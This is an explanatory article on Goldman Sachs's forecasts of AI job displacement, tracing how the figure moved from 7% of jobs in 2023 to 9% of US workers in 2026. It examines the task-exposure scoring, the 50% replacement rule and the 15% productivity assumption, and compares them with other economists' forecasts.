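# How Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI job displacement rose to 9% of US workers

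## What does the 9% figure say?

As of late 2026, Goldman Sachs forecasts that about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, will lose their present jobs over roughly ten years as businesses adopt artificial intelligence. Economists at the New York investment bank have published versions of this forecast since March 2023, a few months after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT.

The economist Joseph Briggs explained the claim on the Goldman Sachs podcast *Exchanges*. He started from a forecast that AI will raise US labor productivity, or output per hour worked, by 15% once businesses have fully adopted it. He then applied what he called the historical elasticity between productivity gains from technology and the displacement of workers, meaning how many percentage points displacement rises for each 1% of productivity growth from technology. This gave an estimate that around 9% of US workers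 would have to leave their current jobs and find new ones.

The forecast therefore depends on productivity rising by about as much as Goldman expects and on AI displacing workers at about the rate earlier technologies did. Briggs spoke of a ten-year period but did not say when it starts. He compared the size of the shock to that of automation in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

Briggs co-leads the global economics team in Goldman Sachs Research, the part of the bank that writes analysis for investors. He wrote the 2025 version of the estimate with Sarah Dong, an economist at the bank. Goldman does business with companies that its research covers, and it tells investors on the first slide of *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (Briggs, 2023) that it "may have a conflict of interest" that could affect the work's objectivity.

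### What the 15 million includes

A worker is displaced when they lose their job because of technology, whether or not they soon find another. For example, a bank teller counts as displaced if their branch closes because customers have switched to a phone app, even if the teller starts at an insurance office three weeks later.

This makes the 9% a gross figure, which counts the jobs people lose but not the jobs they or others gain. Briggs said in the podcast that the US economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, so employment grows by the small difference. If 15 million workers were displaced evenly over ten years, that would be 1.5 million a year, about a twentieth of the jobs already destroyed annually. Briggs expects these workers to find new jobs in the long run. When the host, Allison Nathan, asked whether he foresaw a world in which many people end up without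 work, he said he did not.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and another guest on the same episode, said he expected limited net job losses within five years, which he put at "less than two to four percent". Briggs's 9% is a gross figure, so the two are not estimates of the same quantity. Acemoglu's number is smaller, but he is more pessimistic than Briggs about total employment, because he expects job creation to fall short of job destruction and Briggs does not.

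The headline *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), from the payments-industry news site PYMNTS, could cause the same confusion. The article itself mentions that Goldman also expects AI to create new jobs.

Unemployment is a count at one moment, while job loss is a count over a period, so 15 million workers could be displaced without unemployment rising by 15 million. Similarly, a hotel with 100 guests on any given night may check out 3,000 in a month if each stays one night. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 7.1 million Americans were unemployed in June 2026, fewer than half the number Briggs expects AI to displace. But he expects AI to raise the unemployment rate by less than one percentage point in any given year, because the losses would come over a decade and most of the people affected would find other work within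 a year.

The estimate also does not count layoffs that have already happened. Goldman keeps a separate tally of layoffs that companies have attributed to AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports a total of 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, or 1.4% of the estimated 15 million. The comparison is rough because the tally depends on what employers choose to announce and because displacement is broader than layoffs. Briggs spoke of workers "leaving or being displaced", which includes people who leave before they are dismissed. The 9% does, however, exclude people with no job to lose, such as a graduate who never gets a first job because a firm has stopped hiring.

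Goldman's largest numbers about AI and work measure exposure, the share of an occupation's work that AI could technically do. If software could do half of a payroll clerk's tasks, the clerk's exposure is 50%, even if the employer never buys the software. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) estimates that AI could automate tasks that make up 25% of all US work hours, and that 300 million jobs worldwide are exposed to automation. The same article estimates that 6–7% of workers will lose their jobs to AI over about ten years. Goldman has never forecast that a quarter of American workers, or 300 million people, will lose their jobs.

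### Nine percent of what?

Briggs said "all workers in the US" but did not specify which count of workers that meant. Dividing 15 million by 0.09 gives about 167 million, and three official totals could be the base for the 9% figure.

The civilian labor force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, was 170.1 million in May 2026 and 169.4 million in June. In June, 162.3 million people had jobs. Both measures come from the government's monthly survey of households. The third candidate is payroll employment, the total behind the monthly headlines about jobs gained or lost, which comes from a survey of employers. It excludes farm workers, private household workers and most of the self-employed, and it counts a person with two payroll jobs twice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the household survey as broader in scope.

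Goldman's figure of 15 million is closer to 9% of the labor force (15.2 million) than to 9% of people with jobs (14.6 million). But Goldman rounds heavily, so it could still have used the number of people with jobs. That would be the more logical base, since unemployed people have no job to lose. Payroll employment is a less likely base because it leaves out some workers.

A second pair of Goldman numbers also points to the labor force. *Humans could go the way of horses* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Briggs and Dong equated a 0.6 percentage point rise in the unemployment rate with 1 million more unemployed people. Dividing 1 million by 0.006 again gives about 167 million, and the unemployment rate is by definition a share of the labor force. These are round numbers, so the exact agreement is partly luck.

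Nine percent of the labor force is only about 600,000 people more than 9% of people with jobs. The labor force had grown to 170.7 million by October 2026, according to that month's edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and 9% of it was 15.4 million. The earlier estimate of 6–7% is 10 to 12 million workers on the same base.

### The successive figures

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published the first estimate in the series on 26 March 2023, in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They scored occupations by the share of tasks that AI could do and assumed, "for illustration", that AI would replace workers in jobs where that share was at least half. Those jobs made up 7% of US employment. AI would more likely help than replace workers in another 63%, and would hardly affect the remaining 30%.

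In August 2025, Briggs and Dong estimated in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) that AI could displace 6–7% of the workforce if businesses adopted it widely, with a range of 3% to 14% under different assumptions. They repeated the 6–7% estimate in January 2026. The estimate rose to 9% in June, and Briggs restated it in a note of 22 October, which Lichtenberg (2026) described the same day in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

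| Date | Figure | Goldman's wording | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7% | "7% of current US employment being substituted by AI" | Jobs in which AI could do at least half of the tasks | Hatzius and colleagues |
| August 2025 | 6–7% (range 3–14%) | "could displace 6-7% of the US workforce" | Displacement, based on the stock of unemployed workers | Goldman Sachs |
| January 2026 | 6–7% | "6-7% of jobs will be displaced over the adoption period" | As in August 2025 | Edwards |
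| June 2026 | About 9%, or 15 million | "around nine percent of all workers in the US will be reallocated" | Displacement, based on the flow of workers out of existing jobs | Goldman Sachs |
| October 2026 | Up to 9% | "displaced during the AI transition" | As in June 2026 | Lichtenberg |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be read as a time series. The 7% from 2023 is the share of jobs that passed a test of what AI could do, while the 6–7% from 2025 is an estimate of people losing work. Between January and June 2026 the measure changed again, from a stock to a flow, while the forecast of a 15% gain in productivity stayed the same. The rise to 9% therefore reflects a change in method and doesn't show that Goldman's economists had grown more worried about the technology.

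### Dates and wording

The 9% figure became public on 25 June 2026, when the financial site Seeking Alpha reported on Briggs's new research and PYMNTS summarized the report. Goldman's own website still gave 6–7% on 18 March, so Goldman revised the estimate at some point in the fourteen weeks between. The podcast episode, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect Jobs?* (2026), is often the easiest source to find because Goldman posted a full transcript, but it came out later. Briggs and Nathan recorded it in June to accompany an issue of Goldman's *Top of Mind* report on the question of an AI "job apocalypse". It was released on 2 July, according to both its directory listing and MIT's *Goldman Sachs Exchanges* (2026), a notice of Acemoglu's appearance.

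Lichtenberg pointed out that in the podcast Briggs first described the 9% as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", whereas the October note describes them as "displaced". The transcript gives little support for reading this as a more pessimistic forecast, although "reallocated" assumes that a new job is waiting and "displaced" does not. Briggs said "reallocated" once. After Nathan remarked that 9% was a pretty big number, Briggs spoke in his next answer of "workers being displaced by AI", meaning the same 15 million people. Goldman had also used "displace" in August 2025 and January 2026, so "reallocated" was the exception.

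The more substantive change is in the wording around the 9%. In June, PYMNTS reported the estimate as "over 9%" and Briggs himself said "around nine percent", but by October it had become "up to 9%". That last phrase is Lichtenberg's paraphrase, but 赵 also reports, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, a Chinese-language article about the note on the financial site Wallstreetcn, that at most about 9% of employees would leave their present posts, perhaps only temporarily. "Around" describes a central estimate, which the outcome could exceed or fall short of, while "up to" describes a ceiling. Taken literally, "over 9%" and "up to 9%" cannot both be right, yet both rest on the same 15% productivity forecast. Under the October wording, 15 million is the most workers Goldman would expect AI to displace if that forecast holds, and the expected number could be lower.

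## How did the 2023 analysis get from tasks to 7% of jobs?

The March 2023 report by Hatzius and colleagues credits the analysis in its title to Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani. They used a government database and several assumptions about generative AI to estimate what share of each occupation's work the technology could do.

### Scoring the occupations

Briggs and Kodnani took their data from O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks and skills that make up each occupation. O\*NET lists about 19,000 tasks for roughly 1,000 occupations. According to *Working with AI* (2025), it groups the tasks into increasingly broad levels, the broadest of which has 41 "generalized work activities" such as getting information or scheduling work. Briggs and Kodnani used this broadest level for over 900 occupations.

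They classed 13 of these activities as open to automation, based on a review of the literature on likely uses of generative AI. All 13 involve handling information or organizing work: gathering, processing, analyzing, recording and interpreting information, estimating quantities, monitoring processes, identifying objects, checking compliance with standards, keeping knowledge up to date, scheduling, planning, and administration. They gave the total as 39 activities, not 41, and did not explain the difference. The activities they left out include making decisions and solving problems, working with computers, selling, and communicating with people outside the organization. They treated any activity they left out as work that AI could not do, however easy it was.

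They also set a limit on difficulty. O\*NET asks workers what level of each activity their job requires, on a 7-point scale with examples to guide them. For checking compliance, the examples in Goldman's appendix are reviewing forms for completeness (level 1), evaluating a complicated insurance claim (level 4) and ruling on a complicated motion in court (level 6). In the baseline, they assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4. This was a guess about how capable AI would eventually become, since the report describes its weaker scenario as one in which AI is "only ultimately able" to do easier tasks.

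Briggs and Kodnani scored each occupation by averaging its essential tasks, weighted by importance and complexity, but they did not publish a formula. O\*NET rates importance from 1 to 5 and level from 0 to 7. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares several measures of exposure, rescales the two ratings and multiplies them. If Goldman did something similar, an occupation's exposure is the sum of importance × level for the activities AI can do, divided by the same sum for all its activities.

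The table applies that formula to two invented occupations with only four activities each.

| Activity | On Goldman's list? | Permit clerk | Licensing clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing information | Yes | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 3.5 = 14 |
| Performing administrative activities | Yes | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Working directly with the public | No | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Communicating with colleagues | No | 5 × 2 = 10 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
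| Exposure | | 24 of 50 = 48% | 26 of 50 = 52% |

The two jobs are almost the same. The licensing clerk's information processing is half a level harder, and communicating with colleagues is slightly less important in the clerk's job.

Finally, Briggs and Kodnani assumed that AI could not automate occupations in which workers spend a significant share of their time outdoors or doing physical labor, so they did not count a roofer's paperwork, for example, as work AI could automate.

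### What the scores showed

About two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure to AI automation, and AI could do between a quarter and a half of the work in most of them. After weighting each occupation by its employment, Briggs and Kodnani estimated that AI could automate one-fourth of all US work tasks. The share was 46% in office and administrative support and 44% in legal work, but 6% in construction, 4% in installation and repair, and 1% in building cleaning and grounds maintenance. A similar estimate for the euro area was 24%.

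They then varied the assumptions. With a ceiling at level 2, the exposed share of US work fell to 14%, but with a ceiling at level 6 it rose only to 27%. The highest figure, 35%, came from a scenario in which AI works with robots and can therefore automate physical tasks. The report's text gives the range as 15–35%, although the lowest bar in its chart is 14%.

The 25% baseline was lower than four of the five earlier outside estimates that Briggs and Kodnani cited. Those four ranged from 34% to 47%, and the fifth was 23%. They attributed the difference mainly to their narrower focus on generative AI, since some of the other studies included robotics and related technologies.

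### Testing the difficulty ceiling

O\*NET records one level per activity for a whole job. It asks workers what level of the activity "is needed to perform your current job", according to *O\*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates* (Crawford, Reeder and colleagues, 2021). A worker who spends most of the week on simple lookups and one afternoon on a hard investigation may well answer with the investigation in mind.

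In *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?*, Matuschak raised this problem in notes on the Goldman report. O\*NET rates market research analysts at 5.35 for getting information, which is above the ceiling, so AI would apparently replace none of that work. But much of it is surely easier than 5.35. AI could do that part, and "a large team could perhaps become a small one". If so, Goldman underestimated exposure, though Matuschak was unsure how the weighted average worked.

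The objection depends on how Goldman counted activities rated above the ceiling of level 4. Suppose O\*NET rated the licensing clerk's information processing at 4.5 instead of 3.5. If Goldman excluded activities above level 4, the clerk's exposure would fall from 52% to 22%. If it counted the first 4 of the 4.5 levels, exposure would stay at 52%.

Briggs and Kodnani did not specify whether they gave partial credit for activities rated above the ceiling, but their scenarios seem more consistent with partial credit. Lowering the ceiling from 4 to 2 reduced the exposed share of work from 25% to 14%, or 56% of the original share. Without partial credit, more than half of the exposed work would have to be activities rated 2 or below, the level of completing routine paperwork, and weighting by complexity gives such work little weight. With partial credit, an activity rated 3.6 would keep 2 ÷ 3.6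 of its exposure, which is also 56%. The small increase from raising the ceiling to 6 would also make sense if most of the exposed activities were rated near or below 4. If they did give partial credit, the market research analyst would have received about three-quarters credit for getting information, and Matuschak's objection is weaker than it first appears.

Another weakness is that the scale measures how demanding work is for people. Goldman's appendix puts checking whether baking bread is done at level 2 and studying international tax laws at level 6, but a language model can read tax law more easily than it can check bread in an oven. The examples workers had used to judge difficulty also predated modern AI. Crawford and colleagues, who updated them for the Department of Labor's O\*NET program, wrote that nobody had revised them since the mid-1990s. Their update changed 32 of the 123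 examples for work activities.

### The ceiling in late 2026

A ceiling at level 4 is now far too low for most of the 13 activities. The appendix's level 6 examples include compiling data for a complex scientific report, learning about a fast-changing technology and explaining a physics experiment to a general audience, all of which current AI models do routinely. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark of business work, frontier models scored 0.88 on 114 items matched to economists, although those items covered only two of the occupation's ten relevant activities. Other level 6 examples remain human work for reasons that have little to do with difficulty, such as ruling on a motion, which judges do because the law gives them that authority.

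Raising the ceiling alone would not change Goldman's exposure figure much, since its scenario with a ceiling at level 6 gave 27%. The list of 13 activities now looks like the more restrictive assumption. If Goldman added "working directly with the public" to the list, which AI customer-service agents now do, the permit clerk's exposure would rise from 48% to 80%.

The ranking of occupations supports the same conclusion. Goldman's 2023 figure for computer and mathematical occupations was 29%, below community and social services at 33% and barely above farming at 28%. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) uses data from the AI company Anthropic in which computer programmers have the highest score, 0.745. Customer service representatives are second at 0.701, and market research analysts are fifth. Those scores draw on how people use Anthropic's model Claude, so they partly reflect who its customers are,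 but programming is still unlikely to have only average exposure.

However, a new analysis would not raise every occupation's score. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models rate O\*NET tasks against a description of a 2026 system that can plan, browse the web and use office software. They compared the results with the best-known earlier ratings, which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues produced partly with GPT-4 for *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). In the version of the new scores adjusted to match observed Claude use, market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. But pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21, because the new method gave more weight to physical presence and live interaction. The seven models were fairly small, which Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge may have made them too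 conservative about what larger systems can do.

Goldman Sachs was still publishing the 25% figure for US work hours in March 2026. That figure is best read as an estimate based on what economists expected of AI in 2023.

### How 18% of the world's work became 300 million jobs

Briggs and Kodnani extended their US and European results to other countries by adjusting for differences in the mix of industries. They also assumed that AI would not affect agriculture in emerging economies, where farming is organized very differently. They estimated that AI could automate 18% of work worldwide, the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs, with larger shares in rich countries than in poor ones.

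The 300 million figure adds together parts of jobs. If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four bookkeepers, their combined exposure would equal one full-time job, but each would still have three-quarters of their work left. Many more than 300 million people therefore do work that is partly exposed, though far fewer than 300 million could lose their jobs. In its public summary of the report, Goldman Sachs wrote that "not all that automated work will translate into layoffs".

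The number of jobs Goldman started from is unclear. If 300 million is 18% of the total, the total is about 1.7 billion, although more than three billion people work worldwide. Workplace Insight's *Generative artificial intelligence set to boost GDP* described the figure as covering "the world's major economies", which would explain the smaller total, but Goldman presented it as a global estimate.

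Many news reports treated exposure as job loss. Three days after publication, the human resources association SHRM wrote in *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023) that Goldman's economists predicted these jobs "could be eliminated", but noted that new jobs had historically made up for such losses. Silicon Republic published *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* (2023) the same day. In September, Prakash (2023) wrote in *Fortune* of a projection that 300 million jobs "will be lost to automation", which also turned a possibility into a certainty. Two years later, Smith (2025) repeated the error in the headline *Goldman Sachs Is Saying 300m Jobs Will Be Lost to AI*. CTV News' *300 million jobs could be affected by latest wave of AI* was more accurate, describing the jobs in its opening sentence as being "automated in some way".

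These headlines were wrong even on Goldman's assumptions. Goldman estimated that AI could automate 25% of work in the US, but it classed only 7% of US employment as jobs that AI would replace.

### The 50% rule

Briggs and Kodnani got from 25% to 7% by sorting occupations into three groups according to exposure:

| Exposure of the occupation | Assumed effect | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
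| 50% or more | AI substitutes for the workers | 7% |
| 10–49% | AI complements the workers | 63% |
| Below 10% | Little or no effect | 30% |

The reasoning is that workers who lose a small part of their tasks to software can spend the time on the rest, but those who lose most of them may no longer be worth employing. Briggs and Kodnani gave no evidence that employers start replacing people at 50% rather than at, say, 40% or 70%.

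Suppose the two invented occupations each have 100,000 workers, with 48% exposure for permit clerks and 52% for licensing clerks. Under the rule, AI replaces every licensing clerk and no permit clerks. Yet it could do nearly the same amount of work in both occupations, equal to 48,000 full-time jobs for permit clerks and 52,000 for licensing clerks. If the line were at 45%, AI would replace all 200,000 clerks, and at 55% it would replace none.

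The same effect shows up in Goldman's results. By Matuschak's reading of the report's chart, about 40% of legal jobs, 35% of office support jobs and 10% of architecture and engineering jobs are above the 50% line. Office support has slightly higher average exposure than legal work (46% against 44%), but a smaller share of its jobs count as replaced. Architecture and engineering is only seven points below legal work in average exposure, but its share of replaced jobs is about a quarter as large. Under the rule, the result depends on how many workers happen to be in occupations just above 50%.

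Employers can also cut part of a workforce. If demand for permits stayed the same and AI took over 48% of the work, an office with 100 permit clerks might need only 52 of them, even though the rule counts the occupation as complemented. Another office might keep its licensing clerks because cheaper licensing brings in more applications or because the remaining 48% of the work still needs people. Briggs and Kodnani acknowledged that the outcome would depend on how partial savings changed demand for labor and the content of jobs, but the rule leaves this out.

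Another way to test the 7% is to keep the same cut-offs but use a different measure of exposure. Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, estimated that large language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. The corresponding shares in Goldman's analysis are 70% and 7%. The shares are fairly close at the 10% cut-off, but at the 50% cut-off Eloundou and colleagues' share is almost three times Goldman's. They counted a task as affected if AI could make it significantly faster at the same quality. That doesn't mean AI could replace the worker, so their 19% is not a competing estimate of job loss.

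A single set of ratings can produce very different counts, depending on how much credit goes to tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software or the ability to interpret images. Mouchel and colleagues used the 2023 ratings to count the US workers in occupations with exposure above 50%. The count was 5.5 million (about 4% of the workers covered) with no credit for such tasks and 74.1 million (about 57%) with full credit. They argue that no data can settle how much credit is right. With their own ratings, before any adjustment to match Claude use, the range was narrower, from 13.9 million to 48.7 million.

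Goldman's 7% might also have been much higher with a higher ceiling on task difficulty. The report doesn't give the share of jobs above the line when AI can do level 6 tasks. But its forecast of productivity growth nearly doubles in that scenario, while exposure rises only from 25% to 27%. That rise seems too small to explain the extra growth unless many more jobs cross the line.

All of this supports reading the 7% as the result of a rule that Briggs and Kodnani assumed "for illustration", which is how they introduced it. That qualification was easy to overlook. The key to their chart labels jobs above the line "Likely Replacement", and a slide that Briggs presented in November 2023 is titled "Replacement in Legal and Administrative Fields, Productivity-Enhancement Elsewhere". *AI and the Labor Market, Assessing the Evidence*, from the Washington policy institute American Action Forum, later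 said the study "estimated" that AI could replace about 7% of jobs. Briggs and Kodnani also used the figure in their productivity forecast, whose baseline assumes that AI fully displaces about 7% of workers.

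## Where does the 15% productivity assumption come from?

The 9% estimate is the 15% productivity forecast multiplied by 0.6, the upper end of Briggs's range for the elasticity. This multiplier dates from June 2026, but the 15% comes from the same March 2023 report as the 7%.

### From 1.5 points a year to 15%

In that report, Hatzius and colleagues estimated that generative AI could raise annual US labor productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years. Productivity had recently grown by about 1.5% a year, so its growth rate would nearly double. An extra 1.4% a year compounds to 15% over a decade.

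They compared this with the effects of the electric motor and the personal computer. In both cases productivity growth rose by about 1.5 points a year for ten years, but the boom began some 20 years after the invention, when about half of businesses had adopted it. These are only two precedents, and steam power raised productivity growth much less. Bales (2026), in *The silent wager*, a paper from the German development bank KfW, puts steam's contribution to British productivity growth at 0.2–0.3% a year, or 2–3% over a decade, even after high-pressure engines spread in the 1830s.

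Goldman's ten-year period also starts when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. 赵 reports that only 23% of US establishments had built AI into some of their regular work by October 2026, and that Goldman thinks most of the productivity gains are still to come. Bales puts the share at 18% of firms at the end of 2025. If the two figures are comparable and adoption keeps rising at that pace, it will reach half of businesses around 2031 and the ten years will end around 2041.

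### The three channels

Hatzius and colleagues added up three effects. Workers who keep their jobs produce more with AI, employers need fewer hours of labor for the work displaced workers used to do, and displaced workers produce again once they find new jobs. In the baseline, most of the 7% of workers displaced by AI find jobs only slightly less productive than their old ones.

Suppose 100 workers each produce 100 units a year, or 10,000 in total, and AI takes over all the work of seven of them. Output stays at 10,000, but only 93 people are working, so output per worker rises to 107.5. When the seven find new jobs producing 90 units each, total output rises to 10,630 and output per worker falls to 106.3. If AI also makes 63 of the other workers 14% more productive, output per worker reaches about 115. The 7 and the 63 are Goldman's shares of displaced and complemented workers, and the other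 numbers are invented.

For workers who keep their jobs, Hatzius and colleagues relied on five studies of companies that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. Worker productivity at those companies grew 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points a year faster, with a median of 2.6. They acknowledged that such results are hard to extrapolate to generative AI. Early adopters are also likely to be the companies with the most to gain. But the 14% gain in the example above is only 1.3% a year over ten years, so the economy could reach 15% even if the typical worker gained much less than workers at those companies.

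The report also gives results for eight other scenarios. The last column below converts each result to a total, without compounding.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth, points a year | Approximate total uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI | 0.3 | 3% |
| Adoption over 30 years | 0.5 | 15% |
| Adoption over 20 years | 0.7 | 15% |
| Slightly less powerful AI | 0.8 | 8% |
| No labor displacement | 1.3 | 13% |
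| Baseline | 1.5 | 15% |
| Slightly more powerful AI | 2.4 | 24% |
| More labor displacement | 2.4 | 24% |
| Much more powerful AI | 2.9 | 29% |

Slower adoption spreads the same 15% productivity gain, and therefore the same 15 million displaced workers, over more years. That works out to 750,000 workers a year over 20 years, or 500,000 a year over 30.

The assumption about what AI can do matters far more, since it moves the total productivity uplift from 3% to 29%. The baseline assumes AI can do tasks up to difficulty level 4, which is now too low, while the scenario with the most powerful AI goes up to level 6. So under Goldman's own 2023 model, the uplift should now be closer to 29% than to 15%. With a multiplier of 0.6, a 29% uplift would mean displacing about 17% of workers.

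Goldman has nevertheless kept the number. Briggs used it in June 2024, Goldman Sachs published it as "around 15%" in August 2025, and Lichtenberg found the same assumption in the October 2026 note. In *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), a Goldman report on whether spending on AI would pay off, Briggs called higher estimates "possible but premature" because they generally assumed AI well beyond the models of the time. That objection was reasonable in 2024 but is much weaker now. Slow adoption is a better reason for caution, although in Goldman's model it affects only the timing.

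### Is the calculation circular?

The 15% already includes the effect of displacing 7% of workers, and Briggs then uses the 15% to estimate how many workers AI will displace. If most of the 15% came from replacing people, his estimate would mainly reflect his own assumption about displacement.

Displacement accounts for only 2 or 3 points of the 15% total. Without any displacement, Goldman's model still gives extra growth of 1.2 points a year according to the report's text, or 1.3 according to its chart. This is close to the baseline because the workers AI would have displaced keep their jobs and become more productive instead.

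Feeding the 9% back into the productivity forecast shows how much the circularity matters. If 7 points of displacement add 2–3 points of productivity, each further point of displacement adds 0.3–0.4. Replacing 7% with 9% would raise the productivity uplift to nearly 16%, which implies slightly more displacement. Repeating the calculation until the two figures are consistent gives displacement of about 9.5%, so the circularity adds only about half a point.

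A more serious problem is that the multiplier takes no account of where productivity growth comes from. In the scenario where AI displaces nobody, multiplying the productivity uplift of 12–13% by 0.6 still gives displacement of 7–8%, or 12 to 13 million people. The 9% estimate is too high if AI mainly helps people do their existing jobs, and too low if companies mainly use it to replace them. Briggs in effect assumes that AI will do both in about the same proportions as earlier technologies did.

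### Goldman's lower forecast for growth

Goldman's forecasts for the whole economy have never included an extra 1.5 points of growth a year. Briggs and Kodnani estimated in Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* that AI would add 0.4 points to annual US growth by 2034. Their estimate was lower partly because investment in information technology had already driven much of the recent growth in productivity, so their forecasts already included some of the benefit, and partly because they expected productivity growth from other sources to slow. They also expected adoption to take time, and left their US forecasts unchanged until 2027.

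In 2024 Briggs calculated that, without the offsetting effects, AI would raise the level of US GDP by 6.1% by 2034, well under half of the eventual 15%. If productivity rose by the same amount, the 0.6 multiplier would imply that 3.7% of workers, or about 6 million, were displaced by then. Goldman may have brought its timetable forward since, but the 15 million is clearly a total for the whole transition, not a forecast for the mid-2030s.

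In 2024, Briggs also described the 15% as "gross upside", meaning before offsets. One offset was that companies would pay for AI partly by spending less on other technologies. Some of those technologies would also have displaced workers, so part of the 9% may be people who would have lost their jobs to different software or machines without AI. The number of *additional* displaced workers could therefore be smaller than 15 million.

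### Acemoglu's forecast

The best-known lower forecast comes from Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. TFP is output per combined unit of labor and capital, so it doesn't rise just because workers get more equipment. Acemoglu explained his calculation in an interview that Nathan and Grimberg published alongside Briggs's article.

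Acemoglu used ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. He then assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of these within ten years, which left 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested labor cost savings of 27% on such tasks. Since labor is only part of the cost of production, total factor productivity would rise by 0.66%, which Acemoglu reduced to 0.53% because AI would do less well on tasks that are hard to learn. He estimated that GDP would rise by about 0.9%.

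Goldman's 15% productivity gain is equivalent to a 9.2% gain in total factor productivity, which Briggs calculated by multiplying the 15% by labor's 62% share of output. (The 9.2% is unrelated to the 9% of workers.) The other 6 points come from investment, assuming businesses build enough equipment and software to match the extra productive capacity.

Briggs broke down the gap of 8.7 points between his TFP figure and Acemoglu's:

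| Reason for the difference | Points of TFP |
|---|---|
| Goldman counts more tasks as exposed | 0.3 |
| Goldman assumes AI eventually automates all exposed tasks, not just those that are cost-effective today | 4.3 |
| Goldman uses a wider set of studies of cost savings | 0.9 |
| Goldman expects a larger increase in output from workers who keep their jobs | 0.8 |
| Goldman counts displaced workers' new jobs and newly created tasks | 2.4 |

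Half of the gap comes from disagreement over how much of the work AI could do will be worth automating. Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models. Costs have also changed. 卜 writes in *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝，高盛：1500万美国工人或将经历岗位转移*, a Chinese-language article on Goldman's June 2026 report, that AI coding agents already cost less than human developers, although other kinds of work still face more constraints.

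The two forecasts also cover different periods. Acemoglu's covers the ten years after 2024, while Goldman's 15% applies after full adoption, whenever that happens. Acemoglu told Nathan that the disagreement was more about timing than about the technology's ultimate promise, and Briggs accepted that much automation might not pay within ten years. The fairer comparison is between Acemoglu's 0.9% for GDP and Goldman's 6.1% by 2034, which is still about seven times as large.

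Acemoglu's method can also produce larger numbers. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists several later estimates that use similar reasoning. In June 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth *a year*, about ten times his result. Economists at the OECD estimated in December 2024 that AI would add 0.4–0.9 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth. Over ten years that is about 4–9%, or between a quarter and three-fifths of Goldman's 15%.

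### Other forecasts below 15%

In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* projected that in 2035 both TFP and GDP would be 1.5% higher because of AI. The gain would grow to almost 3% in 2055 and reach 3.7% two decades later. The University of Pennsylvania group followed Acemoglu's method but estimated that 40% of GDP was exposed to AI, twice his figure.

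Acemoglu and Penn Wharton base their estimates of exposure on the same ratings, which sort tasks by how much of each AI could do. They differ on how to treat tasks that AI could do between 50% and 90% of. Eloundou and colleagues gave this category a score of 0.5 for convenience. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half of each task, and left the category out. Penn Wharton used the original definition and counted these tasks as 70% exposed, which seems to be the better reading.

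Penn Wharton kept Acemoglu's assumption that only 23% of exposed work would be worth automating, at least at first, so its forecast is not independent of his on the most important point. Without that limit, the same formula gives a TFP gain close to Goldman's 9.2%. If AI took over all the exposed work and cut its labor cost by 25%, TFP would rise by about 6%, using Goldman's figure for labor's share of output. With the 40% savings Penn Wharton expects in later decades, it would rise by about 10%. Penn Wharton also left out new products, new tasks and any effect of AI on innovation, all of which could raise the total.

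More recent official forecasts are also low. Bales reports that in 2026 the Congressional Budget Office assumed AI would add 0.1 points a year to growth and make GDP 1% larger by 2036. In 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas had estimated 0.3 points. Bales says Goldman also forecasts 0.3 points, starting in 2027, and classes that forecast as optimistic. An extra 1.5 points a year would be five times Goldman's forecast.

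US productivity grew by 2.3% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, up from an average of about 1.4% before generative AI. Bales says it is unclear whether AI or the business cycle caused the increase. Some of the improvement came too early for AI to have caused it. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy’s Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) puts average growth over the previous five years at 2%, and ChatGPT did not exist for the first two of those years.

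### Forecasts above 15%

In May 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek estimated an uplift of 18% over ten years, as Cunningham reports. Their calculation is much simpler than Goldman's. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work makes up 60% of the economy, total productivity rises by 18%. They also considered a scenario in which AI speeds up innovation and adds another percentage point to annual growth. Goldman's baseline leaves out this effect, which may be its largest omission if AI takes over much of scientific research.

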